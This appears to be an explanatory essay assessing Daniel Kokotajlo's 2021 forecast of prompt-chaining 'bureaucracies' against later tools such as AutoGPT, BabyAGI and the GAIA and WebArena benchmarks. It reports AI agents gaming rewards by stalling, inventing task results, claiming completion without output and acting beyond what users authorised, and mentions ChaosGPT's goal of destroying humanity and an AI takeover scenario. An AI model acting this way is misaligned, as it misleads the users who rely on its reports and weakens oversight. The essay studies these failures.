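# The 2021 prediction of agent bureaucracies built from prompted language models

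## What the 2021 forecast said about bureaucracies

On 6 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* on LessWrong, an online forum where artificial intelligence is a long-standing topic. The essay is an imagined history of the years 2022 to 2026. Much of it concerns chips, propaganda and chatbots, but it also discusses programs that make a series of requests to a language model, feeding the answers from one step into the next, to do jobs too big for a single request. Few people were writing such programs at the time. Kokotajlo called them bureaucracies. He expected most of them to disappoint for the first few years, but thought that by 2026 their successors would run errands and do paid work.

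He wrote the essay for the *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, which he organised with Katja Grace. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued this way to 2026. He admitted that he made up a good deal of the detail, and that he moved on when a step seemed implausible but he could think of nothing better. The cross-post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, which can mislead because the whole story is much less likely than any one step. If each of the five years had an even chance of going roughly as written, given the years before it, the whole story would have a chance of (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

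Looking back on the essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Kokotajlo acknowledged that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, and said he had never been confident of every part. It therefore makes sense to grade the claims individually. However, he didn't assign them probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration.

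The story stops in 2026 only because he found the next part hard to write. In a later review of his own essay, he explained that AI takes over in the unfinished chapter for 2027, and he challenged readers to name an ability it would need for this that his 2026 systems didn't already have in some weak form. The claims about assistants therefore matter more than they first seem to.

### Models, prompts and passes

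A language model is a neural network that a developer has trained to continue text. The network is in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A user or program supplies some text, called the prompt, which the model splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model runs the tokens through its layers once, in what is called a forward pass, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts another pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

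Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question. Kokotajlo compared a pass to the snap judgment of someone with a lot of experience. If a problem needs more steps than one pass can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result for later passes to read. Kokotajlo called this notes-to-self, but researchers soon settled on the name "chain of thought".

Developers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning on good conversations, for instance, turns a model that continues text into a chatbot. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training shifts it towards whatever scored well. The original version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set off much of the excitement in 2020 and 2021, had neither kind of training. It continued whatever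 text it received, and much of the skill in using it was in writing the prompt.

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a command. The surrounding code, called the scaffold, carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses again. The scaffold also includes the agent's tools, memory and standing instructions. Agents and bureaucracies overlap, but not every bureaucracy is an agent, because a programmer can fix the order of a bureaucracy's steps in advance.

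### The footnote and the two errands

In a footnote to the entry for 2022, Kokotajlo defined a "prompt programming bureaucracy" as code containing several functions that each send a prompt to a large pretrained network and return its output. The name is an analogy with human organisations, which combine the small jobs of many low-level employees into a larger structure.

He gave two examples of skills that people dream about in the 2022 he forecast. The first is a "smart buyer" skill. A user types "Buy me a USB stick", and an outer program takes in the command and activates the skill, which is itself a small bureaucracy. The skill searches, perhaps compares prices and reviews for a few options, and makes the purchase. The second is a "web dev" skill. The user asks for a professor-style personal website and gives access to their files to provide the content.

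The individual pieces could be dull. One prompt function might contain little more than the text of a product page and a request to list the price and the average rating. Another might take five such lists and ask for the best buy. The model makes a judgment at each call, while ordinary code written by a person can determine what to ask and in which order. The weakness is that if the first function returns a wrong price, the second will use it in its comparison.

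Kokotajlo added that part of the dream was for a working app to produce lots of data for training better models. From the first entry on, then, he expected the code that chained prompts together to also supply training data.

### From 2022 to 2026

In the 2022 entry, the first prompt programming libraries (collections of reusable code for building and sending prompts) appear, along with the first bureaucracies. They aren't very useful yet. By 2023 the hype is "insane" and everybody expects assistants any day. Kokotajlo compares it to the earlier excitement over self-driving cars and drone delivery. Venture capital pours into startups that build apps on the new models and libraries. Most of these apps don't work, but some do, which is enough to keep the rest going.

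In an aside about self-driving cars in the same entry, Kokotajlo imagined a minority of "true believers" who hold that existing methods could handle driving if the networks were a couple of orders of magnitude bigger, or if they could crash a hundred thousand times while learning. Nobody can afford either. A program that builds websites can fail a hundred thousand times for much less money. He didn't say so, but this is presumably part of why his forecast had assistants succeeding by 2026 but not cars.

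The entry for 2024 is the most specific about bureaucracies. Some of the apps that failed the year before start working, but they fall far short of expectations and the hype begins to fade. Some bureaucracies now have the model produce a running "stream of consciousness", in which each forward pass leaves notes for the next. Even with fine-tuning, this works much less well than people had hoped, because the stream drifts off in a silly direction and ends in gibberish. Kokotajlo wrote that it is easy to build a bureaucracy, fine-tune it and get impressive results, but that on most jobs nobody can yet "get it to do OK all the time." He expected the errors to be stupid and visible. For example, a system trained to lengthen conversations would stall blatantly, and its makers would notice and change what they rewarded.

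Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 making models bigger would be out of fashion, and developers would instead let them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before they answered. Companies would employ experts to invent better designs and tune them by trial and error. Unlike earlier bureaucracies, which relied on prompting alone, the new ones would combine a large pretrained model with many other learned components. Developers would then train the whole system with reinforcement learning until it pursued tasks "in a sort of agentic way". Kokotajlo's main example was a system that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, at the level of human experts.

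The same technique then makes the assistants of 2026 "finally work for various serious economic tasks". People now do the things they had dreamed of doing with GPT-3, and companies sell them, although world economic growth has not sped up. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for help with things. Alongside questions about wearing shorts and a cover letter, Kokotajlo's sample requests include an order for more toothpaste and an air purifier, the kind of shopping that people only dreamed of handing to an assistant four years earlier in the story.

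The forecast's entries on model size are hard to reconcile. The biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters. Nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet by 2025 models have "trillions". In the 2026 entry, after a year in which size supposedly didn't matter, Kokotajlo explained the assistants' success by writing that "it just took bigger and more advanced models". A sympathetic reader could conclude that he credited longer running, training the system as a whole, or scale. This ambiguity matters when judging whether he had the cause right.

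### Nine claims

Without the story around them, the predictions about bureaucracies come down to nine claims that later events can support or contradict.

Mechanism:

1. Programmers get more out of language models by writing code that combines prompt functions, and they assemble small skills into larger assistants.
2. By 2025 progress comes from running models longer inside better-designed bureaucracies, more than from making the models bigger.
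3. Training the whole system with reinforcement learning, with learned parts replacing much of the hand-written prompting, is what produces assistants that work.

Timing:

4. In 2022 the first libraries and bureaucracies appear and are not very useful.
5. In 2023 investors fund a crowd of apps, most of which don't work.
6. In 2024 some of the failed apps start to work while the hype fades.
7. In 2026 assistants succeed at serious economic tasks, and companies make money from them.

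Reliability:

8. As late as 2024, models that write notes to themselves lose the thread, even after fine-tuning.
9. In 2024 it is easy to build a bureaucracy that does impressive things, and for most tasks impossible to build one that does OK every time.

Some of these claims were bolder than others. Claim 5 would be a fair guess about almost any technology in a boom. Claim 3 was much bolder, since it named a particular training method and made everything forecast for 2026 depend on it. Claim 9 is a better prediction than it looks, because it would have been wrong if bureaucracies had either stayed unimpressive in 2024 or become dependable.

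Claim 7 is the hardest to pin down. It implies some reliability, since customers wouldn't accept that an assistant "works" if it fails too often, but Kokotajlo didn't specify an error rate, a task length, or how much supervision a working assistant might need. He had also described the earlier apps as mostly not working, with some exceptions, so the difference between 2023 and 2026 has to be one of degree.

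### Three meanings of one word

Kokotajlo has used "bureaucracy" in more than one sense, and the grade moves with the sense.

The footnote gives the broadest definition. Any code that calls a model several times and joins the results qualifies. This includes a script that summarises ten documents and then summarises the summaries, as well as the most elaborate coding agent, since an agent's loop is code that prompts a model repeatedly. Under this definition, claims 1 and 4 could hardly fail once programmers had easy access to good models, so the forecast deserves only modest credit if they came true. The more important question is how much of the work the joining code did and how much came from improvements in the model it called.

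The 2024 entry uses "bureaucracy" in a second sense, where some of the bureaucracies consist of a model prompting itself through its own notes. There may be only one model and one stream of text, with hardly any structure around it. In this sense, claim 2 is about letting a single model reason for longer, and claim 8 is the central test. This sense also makes some outcomes hard to grade. If developers train a model to write much better notes, the outside code can shrink to almost nothing while the notes grow longer, and a grader could count that as either the bureaucracy's success or its disappearance.

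The third sense is Kokotajlo's own explanation, given five years later. When Collier asked what bureaucracies were, Kokotajlo described frameworks in which one agent calls another and yet another reviews the work. He also gave a different order from the essay's. In the interview, chatbots come first, then chain of thought, then bureaucracies, whereas in the essay bureaucracies arrive in 2022 and the notes appear inside some of them two years later. Elsewhere in the interview he equated bureaucracies with agent frameworks and with scaffolding in general, which is the wide sense again. These differences can be explained by memory, since people tend to remember an idea by what it turned into, and when Collier asked whether anyone had been working on such things in 2021, Kokotajlo said he didn't remember.

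Some of his readers did use the word in the sense that involves several agents. In a LessWrong thread of December 2022, for example, one commenter wrote of "HCH bureaucracies", a reference to a thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which a person answers a question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can delegate in turn. Claim 2 is strong in this sense, because by 2025 much of the progress would have to come from organisations of agents rather than from one model thinking for longer. Claim 4 is also harder to meet, because such organisations would have to exist in 2022.

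The footnote has the strongest claim to be the standard for judging the forecast, since Kokotajlo published it before any of the events. Using it alone would be too generous, though, because nearly everything built with language models would count as a success, including systems that owe very little to the idea of dividing a job among many small prompts. The narrower senses of the term are needed to test whether he predicted something specific.

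### An early disagreement

In December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a LessWrong commenter challenged Kokotajlo's essay in detail under Matthew Barnett's post *Updating my AI timelines*. In the post, Barnett retracted his view that language models would struggle with long sequences of reasoning in which a single mistake can spoil the result. His experience with ChatGPT and other models had persuaded him that this was not a major barrier. The commenter still believed it was, and thought there was a significant chance that human-level AI would never arrive.

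The critic first objected that the year was nearly over and no GPT would order a USB stick. Kokotajlo replied, fairly, that his 2022 entry had only described people dreaming of this. He then went further than the essay, writing that he expected the USB-stick purchase "to work fine by 2024". That date should be graded separately, because in the essay only some unspecified apps work in 2024, and assistants don't succeed generally until 2026.

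The critic said that bureaucracies manage trivial tasks, but that on anything needing a non-trivial amount of context they "reliably get lost in the weeds" and start talking to themselves in circles. Kokotajlo's own entry for 2024 describes the failure in a very similar way, but the two disagreed about whether the problem would pass. The critic expected applications to stay in a "twilight of almost working", with splashy examples and little deployment. Kokotajlo expected fine-tuned bureaucracies to be useful for some fairly autonomous jobs by 2024. He called this his median prediction and said he wasn't confident of it.

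He also worried that the critic's terms would prove too vague to settle anything. He asked whether a long attention span meant a thousand forward passes or a million, and whether a companion or shopping assistant with more than 100,000 daily paying users would count as working. He also asked about Copilot, GitHub's tool for suggesting code as a programmer types. The critic answered that Copilot was not autonomous, because a human was closely involved in everything it did. Another commenter thought this distinction didn't matter, since people were already connecting models to command shells and letting the models run their own code.

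The criticism produced a better test of the forecast than the essay contains. The critic explained in *Updating my AI timelines* that a spam filter does a huge number of identical, independent tasks, so a certain percentage of wrong decisions does no great harm. Ordering materials for a factory is different, because one stupid mistake can stop the whole operation. The critic conceded that the general shape of Kokotajlo's view would hold up and disputed only the size of the effects. The critic found it plausible that a smart buyer would find the best deal on a named laptop, but predicted that people would not give it a standing order to buy a new laptop whenever one came out that was good value and enough of an improvement on the old one, with direct access to the bank account and no supervision.

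## Chaining prompts in ordinary code

A smart buyer needs little code. Kokotajlo never specified its parts, but a natural design has five prompt functions, each calling the same language model with different instructions. A user might type, "Buy me a USB stick, at least 64 GB, under $15, by Friday".

| Prompt function | Input | Output | What ordinary code does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The user's sentence | Item, minimum capacity, price limit, deadline | Checks that the price limit is a number and saves these requirements |
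| Write a search query | The requirements | "USB stick 64GB" | Sends the query to a shop's search page and downloads the first five product pages |
| Extract offers | The text of one product page | Capacity, price, delivery date, rating | Repeats the call for each page, then discards offers that are too small, too expensive or too late |
| Compare offers | The requirements and the remaining offers | The number of the best offer | Checks that this number exists and opens the checkout form |
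| Fill in the order | The chosen offer, the user's address, the form's fields | A value for each field | Checks the total against the $15 limit and submits the form |

The model reads the pages, and the code does the arithmetic, repeats the steps and moves the data between them. Without a language model, a programmer would have to write separate extraction code for every shop and rewrite it whenever a shop changed its layout. With one, a single instruction in English can cover all of them. Splitting the job also kept each prompt short, which mattered in 2021 because GPT-3's context window (the amount of text it could process at once) was only about 2,000 tokens, and a single product page could fill most of that.

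The checks in the last column are weaker than they look. Code can verify that a price is a number, but verifying that it's the right number requires interpreting the page, which is the job the programmer gave to the model.

Suppose one page sells the same stick in two sizes, 32 GB for $11.99 and 64 GB for $18.99, with the smaller size preselected. The extraction function mixes them up and returns "64 GB, $11.99". The code keeps this offer because it meets every requirement, and the comparison function picks it because it's the cheapest. The order function fills in the form, which still has the 32 GB version selected, and the total of $11.99 passes the final check. The user gets the wrong stick, although four of the five functions worked correctly.

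An error in the first function is even harder to catch. If that function leaves out the Friday deadline, no later function can detect the omission, because none of them receives the user's original sentence. The programmer could add a sixth function that compares the completed order with that sentence. It would catch some of these mistakes, but it would call the same fallible model.

### Where the idea came from

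The term "prompt programming" was about a year old when Kokotajlo used it. In 2020 the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who had experimented at length with GPT-3, described writing prompts as a new kind of programming. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell put the term in the title of a paper in early 2021. They argued that the examples in a prompt often do more to help a model locate a task it has already learned than to teach it a new one. Both works were mainly about getting better results from a single prompt.

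People had also begun to combine prompts. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a 2020 LessWrong post, a user described getting two instances of GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. One instance took the first number off the list, and the other added it to a running total. They got the correct sum, 21, for the list 9, 3, 4, 5, though the user twice had to discard a useless reply and ask again. In an earlier attempt, GPT-3 had given 5 as the sum of 0 and 4. The user had worked out the prompts by trial and error and nearly gave up several times. This setup already met the footnote's definition of a bureaucracy, except that a person did what the code was supposed to do.

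An older source is Paul Christiano's alignment research. His thought experiment about a person delegating to copies of themselves came up in the 2022 argument over Kokotajlo's forecast. Ought, a nonprofit that set out to test the idea, describes it on its project page, *Factored Cognition*. The person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can give up to 100 tasks to fast copies, who also have 15 minutes each. In the next version, every copy has 100 copies of its own. Ought uses "factored cognition" to mean dividing thinking into many small tasks that workers can do without knowing the big picture. If it works, researchers can record people doing the small tasks, train a model to imitate them, and then run the model as many times as a hard question requires.

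Kokotajlo had put these pieces together in early 2021, a few months before the forecast, in a thought experiment about what researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power. One of his designs, which he called Amp, starts with an enormous successor to GPT-3. An evolutionary search then runs many candidate programs made of prompts to this model, keeps the best, varies them and runs them again. He imagined about 50,000 candidates and 50,000 rounds, with each candidate calling the model 100 million times. At one call per second, that is about three years of work per candidate.

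A reviewer on LessWrong objected that these numbers describe what goes into the project but not what it would produce. Nobody knew what 50,000 rounds would be enough to achieve. The reviewer calculated that a budget the size of GPT-3's could pay for a smaller search, with about 1,600 candidates, 1,600 rounds and 10,000 calls per run, and asked why nobody had tried it. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for the results in more detail, but said he had lacked the space and time and had also been wary of publishing a persuasive recipe for a very powerful system. He said Amp's appeal was that it would combine the strengths of language models with those of traditional software.

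I think the reviewer was right about Amp, and that the same complaint applies to part of the forecast, because running models longer "in bureaucracies of various designs" is also an input. The forecast is better because it names some outcomes, such as a purchased USB stick, and more realistic because a company's employees do the search instead of artificial evolution.

### The tools of 2021 and 2022

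Two months after the forecast, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) named and tested the technique in *AI Chains*. They defined chaining as breaking a task into steps that separate runs of the model can each complete, with the output of one step going into the prompt of another. They reviewed 73 existing demonstrations of language models and derived eight basic operations from them, such as classifying an input, extracting information, listing ideas, and splitting a text into points or merging points into a text. They drew partly on crowdsourcing, where organisers had long divided big jobs among online workers.

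The main example starts with blunt feedback that Alex's presentation had too much text on the slides, no clear structure and no contact with the audience. When a single prompt asked for a friendlier version with suggestions, the model produced a mostly impersonal paragraph that didn't give concrete advice on all three problems. The chain first extracts the problems, then asks for suggestions about each one in a separate call, and finally merges the results into a paragraph. The separate calls help because a model's earlier words influence its later ones, so in one long answer the advice on the first problem tends to carry over into the advice on the others.

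Twenty people then did a writing task twice, once with a chain and once with an ordinary text box, using Google's LaMDA both times. They got better results with the chain about 82 percent of the time. However, they could inspect and edit whatever passed between the steps, which nobody does for a smart buyer. The experiment is good evidence that chains help a person who can check the steps, but much weaker evidence that a chain can run alone.

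More tools followed in 2022. *PromptChainer* (2022), published in March, presented a visual editor in which pilot users built their own chains. In July Google researchers described "language model cascades", which treat a chain as a probabilistic program. Each step's text is a random variable, so a chain defines a distribution of possible answers. In September Ought released a Python library for writing and debugging chains, along with a tutorial. In October Harrison Chase released the first version of LangChain, an open-source library of ready-made parts for building chains.

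Kokotajlo was therefore right about when the libraries would appear. His date for the bureaucracies themselves was slightly late, since the list-adding experiment dates from 2020 and *AI Chains* from 2021. He deserves moderate credit, because the idea was already in circulation and he had written about it himself. He told Collier that he had simply reasoned about the obvious next steps and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

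His claim that the first bureaucracies would not be very useful is harder to assess. In November 2022 a LessWrong commenter listed parts of the 2022 entry that had failed, such as the predictions that GPT-3 would be obsolete and that giant models handling both images and text would arrive. But the commenter thought Kokotajlo had been right about bureaucracies, because much of the recent progress had come from better prompts and from combining models. If so, chains were already more useful to researchers than his forecast implied. Nobody was letting them make purchases with a credit card, though, and as consumer products they fitted his description better.

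### Who finds the split?

In all of these systems, a person decided how to divide the job. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that deciding how to divide it is the hard part. He was criticizing Christiano's approach to alignment, but the argument applies to bureaucracies of any kind.

Wentworth had worked in several organisations as they grew, and concluded that clean ways of dividing a problem are scarce and that anyone who could find them reliably would make a lot of money. He added that even when a boss explains an entire problem to employees without dividing it, they may still solve the wrong one, which happens constantly in software development. Adding people to check the work doesn't necessarily help, because someone who lacks the background to judge an answer often lacks the background to choose someone who can.

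One commenter thought this was hard to reconcile with the success of large companies. Groups do things that individuals can't, and among startups funded by the investor Y Combinator, those that sold for more tended to have more employees. Wentworth replied that success often causes hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, a hundred people also have a hundred times as many hours as one person, whereas factored cognition requires them to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the thinking. He accepted that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show, but aligning AI would require dividing every subproblem, and a single one that couldn't be divided could ruin the plan.

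Another researcher answered that copies of a model, unlike employees, have no office politics, and that a protocol worked out once will work for all of them, whereas a company has to train each new person. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and said people should test it.

The objection is weaker against Kokotajlo than against Christiano. A company that sells a shopping assistant can choose a task that divides well, pay a programmer to work out how to divide it, and reuse the result a million times. The objection becomes serious for Kokotajlo's broader prediction for 2026, in which assistants do many kinds of work and users bring tasks that no programmer has divided in advance.

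### Experiments with divided problems

In late 2018, Ought ran an early test as a relay. Programmers took turns on puzzles from the website Project Euler, and each had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle passed through 41 players, and none had time to understand enough of the program to find a faulty line of code. The players were inexperienced and many puzzles got little attention, so the result doesn't show that relays can't work, but the bug closely resembles the wrong price in the smart buyer.

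In a later experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews they had not read. An expert who had read the review broke the argument for a claim into steps and supplied quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step looked sound.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full set of steps and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. But those settings were chosen after the results were known, and accuracy fell to 55 percent under others because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

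One of the mistakes shows how seeing only a small part of a problem can mislead a careful worker. The claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. This was clear from the whole review but hard to convey in a short quotation.

The research group EleutherAI did similar experiments with GPT-3 in place of people, starting with nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. When the prompt showed only problems and answers, GPT-3 got 15 percent of the simplest expressions right. When the prompt also showed intermediate steps, and GPT-3 wrote out its own, it got 66 percent right. With three levels of nesting, its accuracy rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. Padding the answer-only prompts with blank tokens, to allow for more computation, didn't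 help, so the improvement seems to have come from the written steps themselves.

EleutherAI also tried separate calls, some to divide a calculation and others to combine the results. Accuracy at the lowest difficulty level rose from 2.8 to 22 percent, but two levels higher it was below 1 percent. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 stayed close to the 20 percent expected from guessing, even with worked solutions in its prompt.

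The contrast between arithmetic and word problems supports Wentworth. In arithmetic, brackets show which calculation to do first, so the problem is already divided into steps. In a word problem, most of the work is finding the right calculations. However, GPT-3 wasn't specifically trained to find them, so its failure doesn't establish what later models could do.

### Pipelines and agents

In the argument over Wentworth's objection, one commenter observed that employees in a working organisation can ignore a bad division of labour and do what is useful. The smart buyer's five functions can't do this because they run in a fixed order, as a pipeline. If an unexpected question comes up at checkout, the pipeline has no step for answering it.

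An agent with tools for searching, opening pages and ordering could improvise. It could notice that the page had the 32 GB stick selected, switch to the larger one, see the price rise to $18.99 and go back to the search results. It could also repeat the same steps without finishing, or buy two sticks by mistake. The programmer no longer knows how many calls a purchase will take or which pages the model will visit. Hobbyists took this approach in 2023 with programs that prompted themselves.

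Pipelines are still useful even though agents have improved. In a December 2024 guide for developers, Anthropic recommended fixed workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for problems whose steps nobody can list beforehand. The same reasoning holds in 2025 and 2026 for work such as sorting support messages or copying totals from invoices. The steps are the same every time, the high volume makes extra calls expensive, and a programmer can test each function separately.

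Developers can also combine an agent with fixed code. In a shopping program, an agent might search the shops and propose an offer. Fixed code would then check the offer against the price limit and allow one payment. The agent could still choose the wrong stick, but it couldn't spend more than $15.

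## AutoGPT and the self-prompting programs of 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only 16 days earlier. A user could type "Buy me a 64 GB USB stick for under $15" as a goal, even though AutoGPT had no smart-buyer function. The program would prompt GPT-4 for a first step, carry it out, and prompt it again.

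Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had shown a similar program on Twitter two days before Richards. He told Fortune (2023) that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company. A friend called the prototype "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, and Nakajima kept the name. He realised only afterwards that the program suited smaller tasks better than founding companies.

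### How the loops worked

Weng (2023), a researcher at OpenAI, reproduced AutoGPT's standing prompt in a survey of agents. The prompt opens with a name, a role and the user's list of goals. It then gives some rules, such as never asking the user for help, and a warning that short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so the model should save anything important to a file. Next is a list of 20 commands, including searching Google, opening a page, running Python code, starting another GPT agent, sending a tweet and doing nothing. Finally, the prompt specifies a reply format with fields for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, self-criticism and one command.

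For the USB stick, the first reply might contain a plan to search, compare and buy, and a command to search Google for prices. The code runs the search, saves the result and sends GPT-4 the whole prompt again with the result added. In outline:

```
goals = ask_user()
history, memory = [], database()

repeat:
    prompt = rules + commands + goals
             + memory.most_relevant(history) + recent(history)
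    reply  = model(prompt)      # thought, plan, criticism, one command
    if reply.command == "task_complete": stop
    if user_approves(reply.command):
        result = execute(reply.command)
        history.add(reply, result)
        memory.save(reply, result)
```

The history soon grew too long for the prompt, so the code stored old steps in a database and retrieved the ones closest in meaning to the current situation.

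BabyAGI worked from a to-do list. One prompt function carried out the task at the top of the list, another wrote new tasks based on the result, and another reordered the list. The cycle then repeated, and nothing in the program defined when the objective was finished. Nakajima published a cut-down version with only 105 lines of code. BabyAGI fitted the definition in Kokotajlo's footnote almost exactly, and one LessWrong commenter said it closely resembled a "Bureaucracy of AIs" they had proposed.

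Unlike the smart buyer's code, AutoGPT's code couldn't check much, because the next step wasn't set in advance. It could check that a reply was in the right format and named a real command, and Weng observed that a lot of the program did this. A pipeline would compare the $15 limit with the total at checkout, but in AutoGPT the limit appeared only in the prompt.

The user stood in for the missing checks. By default, AutoGPT stopped after every reply until the user approved the command, rejected it or typed advice. Users could approve several steps at once or turn on a "continuous mode". The developers advised against this mode in the instructions for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, because the program might "run forever" or do things the user would never have authorised.

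### The reception

Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can bookmark a project by giving it a star. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April 2023, about three weeks after its release, which put it ahead of the programming language Go. BabyAGI had about 12,000, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. A year later AutoGPT had 161,310 stars, and a later count by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, put it at 178,271. More than half of that total came in the first few weeks. A star doesn't show that anyone got useful work out of the program. By 10 August 2023, a blogger had written in *autonomous llm agents* that the AutoGPT hype had already come and gone.

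Some alignment researchers took these programs very seriously. In April 2023 a LessWrong writer listed ten reasons why "agentized" language models, meaning models combined with code that lets them pursue goals flexibly, would change the field. If a hobbyist could build one in about three days, with GPT-4 writing the code, improvements might come just as easily. The writer expected a mixture of good and bad bots and thought the world might eventually need strict global monitoring. The writer was also hopeful, arguing that an agent that plans in English is easy to inspect. A reader objected that it might become more efficient for agents to think in a language of their own.

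Somebody gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. Several commenters were horrified that anyone would try. Another watched the video, found the planning laughably bad, and took the failure as some evidence that wiring GPT models together would never produce general intelligence. Yet another was more worried that "garbage" code around an API worked at all, because the big laboratories would surely do it better. Someone in the thread predicted that within a year the internet would be full of bots thinking things up and acting on them. When someone later asked whether this had happened, the reply was that it had not obviously happened, and the original poster conceded that progress had been a bit slower than expected.

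### How the loops failed

LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* is a complete log of one run of the library's own version of AutoGPT, using GPT-4. The user asks for a table of the winning Boston Marathon times for the five years to 2022. The agent searches the web, finds the results too vague and writes that it must switch to reading a web page, but then searches again. It next reads Wikipedia's list of winners and writes a table to a file. It writes the same table to a second file, then writes a third file with a row added for the cancelled 2020 race. It displays the third file twice and ends with a message that it has generated the table, without including the table itself.

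The times are correct, though only for the men's race. In this run, which LangChain chose to publish as a demonstration, the main loop called GPT-4 nine times for a job that needed perhaps four calls. The instruction to criticise itself made little difference, since the model wrote "None" in the criticism field in seven of the nine replies, including every reply that duplicated a file.

Kokotajlo had expected self-prompting models to get "distracted", but this agent stayed on the subject of marathons. Instead, it failed to use the record of what it had already done, which was in its prompt or its database.

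The programs' tendency to lose track of their goals fit his description much better. One LessWrong user spent a few days with AutoGPT and BabyAGI and was surprised by how badly they did at things GPT-4 could do in a chat, such as writing a series of blog posts from a list or book chapters from an outline. The programs kept getting off track. The user concluded that in ordinary chats, their own constant hints and corrections had helped GPT-4 more than they'd realised. ChaosGPT drifted in the same way, repeatedly returning to its objective without getting any closer to it.

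Invented results match the forecast less closely. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The basic version had no tools, so it executed a task by asking the model to write about it. If the task was to compare prices at three shops, the output could be three plausible but invented prices. BabyAGI would then save them and plan its next tasks around them. Such errors are harder to notice than the gibberish that Kokotajlo forecast.

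Many of these problems got worse as the context window filled up. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, and a couple of web pages could fill most of it. When AutoGPT's code dropped an old step from the prompt, the step got back in only if the database happened to return it. Weng listed limited context among the main weaknesses of such agents, along with poor recovery from unexpected errors and replies in the wrong format. Kokotajlo didn't mention the context window in his entry for 2024. The critic who argued with him in December 2022 came closer by naming context as the problem.

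AutoGPT was also expensive to run. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, and users paid for the whole prompt again at every step. A run of 50 steps, each with 6,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, would have cost about $10. That's a lot for a task like buying a $15 USB stick, particularly if the agent repeats itself in half the steps. The forecast doesn't discuss the cost of individual runs, although the cost of training is one of its main themes.

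### The first careful tests

Anecdotes about a program that 100,000 people have bookmarked are bound to include some spectacular successes and failures. Researchers spent the rest of 2023 building tests with fixed tasks and clear answers.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) collected 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious. One asks for the enrolment in a particular acne trial, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. Each question has a single short answer, which two more people had to reach independently before the question was included. People answered 92 percent correctly, taking roughly 6 to 17 minutes per question. GPT-4 answered 15 percent correctly when the researchers chose the best plugins for it each time.

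AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. On GAIA's easiest questions, which take people at most about five steps, it scored 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4 without tools. On questions of five to ten steps, AutoGPT scored less than 1 percent and plain GPT-4 scored 2 percent, according to figures in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024). Neither answered any of the hardest questions. Giving GPT-4 a loop and a web browser seems to have helped a little on short tasks and not at all on longer ones, although the differences are small. Mialon and colleagues also found AutoGPT slow and called its results disappointing. One of them, Craig Swift, worked for AutoGPT, so they had no obvious motive to criticize it unfairly. AI agents have since become much better at GAIA. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Claude Opus 4 agent scored 64.8 percent on the public questions, and the models of 2026 are stronger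 still.

GAIA tests whether an agent can find information. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also tests whether it can carry out tasks on websites, using working copies of four kinds of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing an online store. Its 812 tasks include finding the best-rated ergonomic chair and posting a question to the right forum. When a task involves changing something on a site, a program checks afterwards that the change was made, rather than relying on the agent's report. Five computer science students completed 78 percent of a sample of the tasks, in under two minutes on average. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14 percent.

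GPT-3.5 tended to fail in familiar ways, by repeating invalid actions, making up answers or running out of steps. A few of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and when GPT-4's prompt included an instruction to stop if a task was impossible, it gave up on 55 percent of the possible ones. Its overall score rose from 11.7 to 14.4 percent without that instruction.

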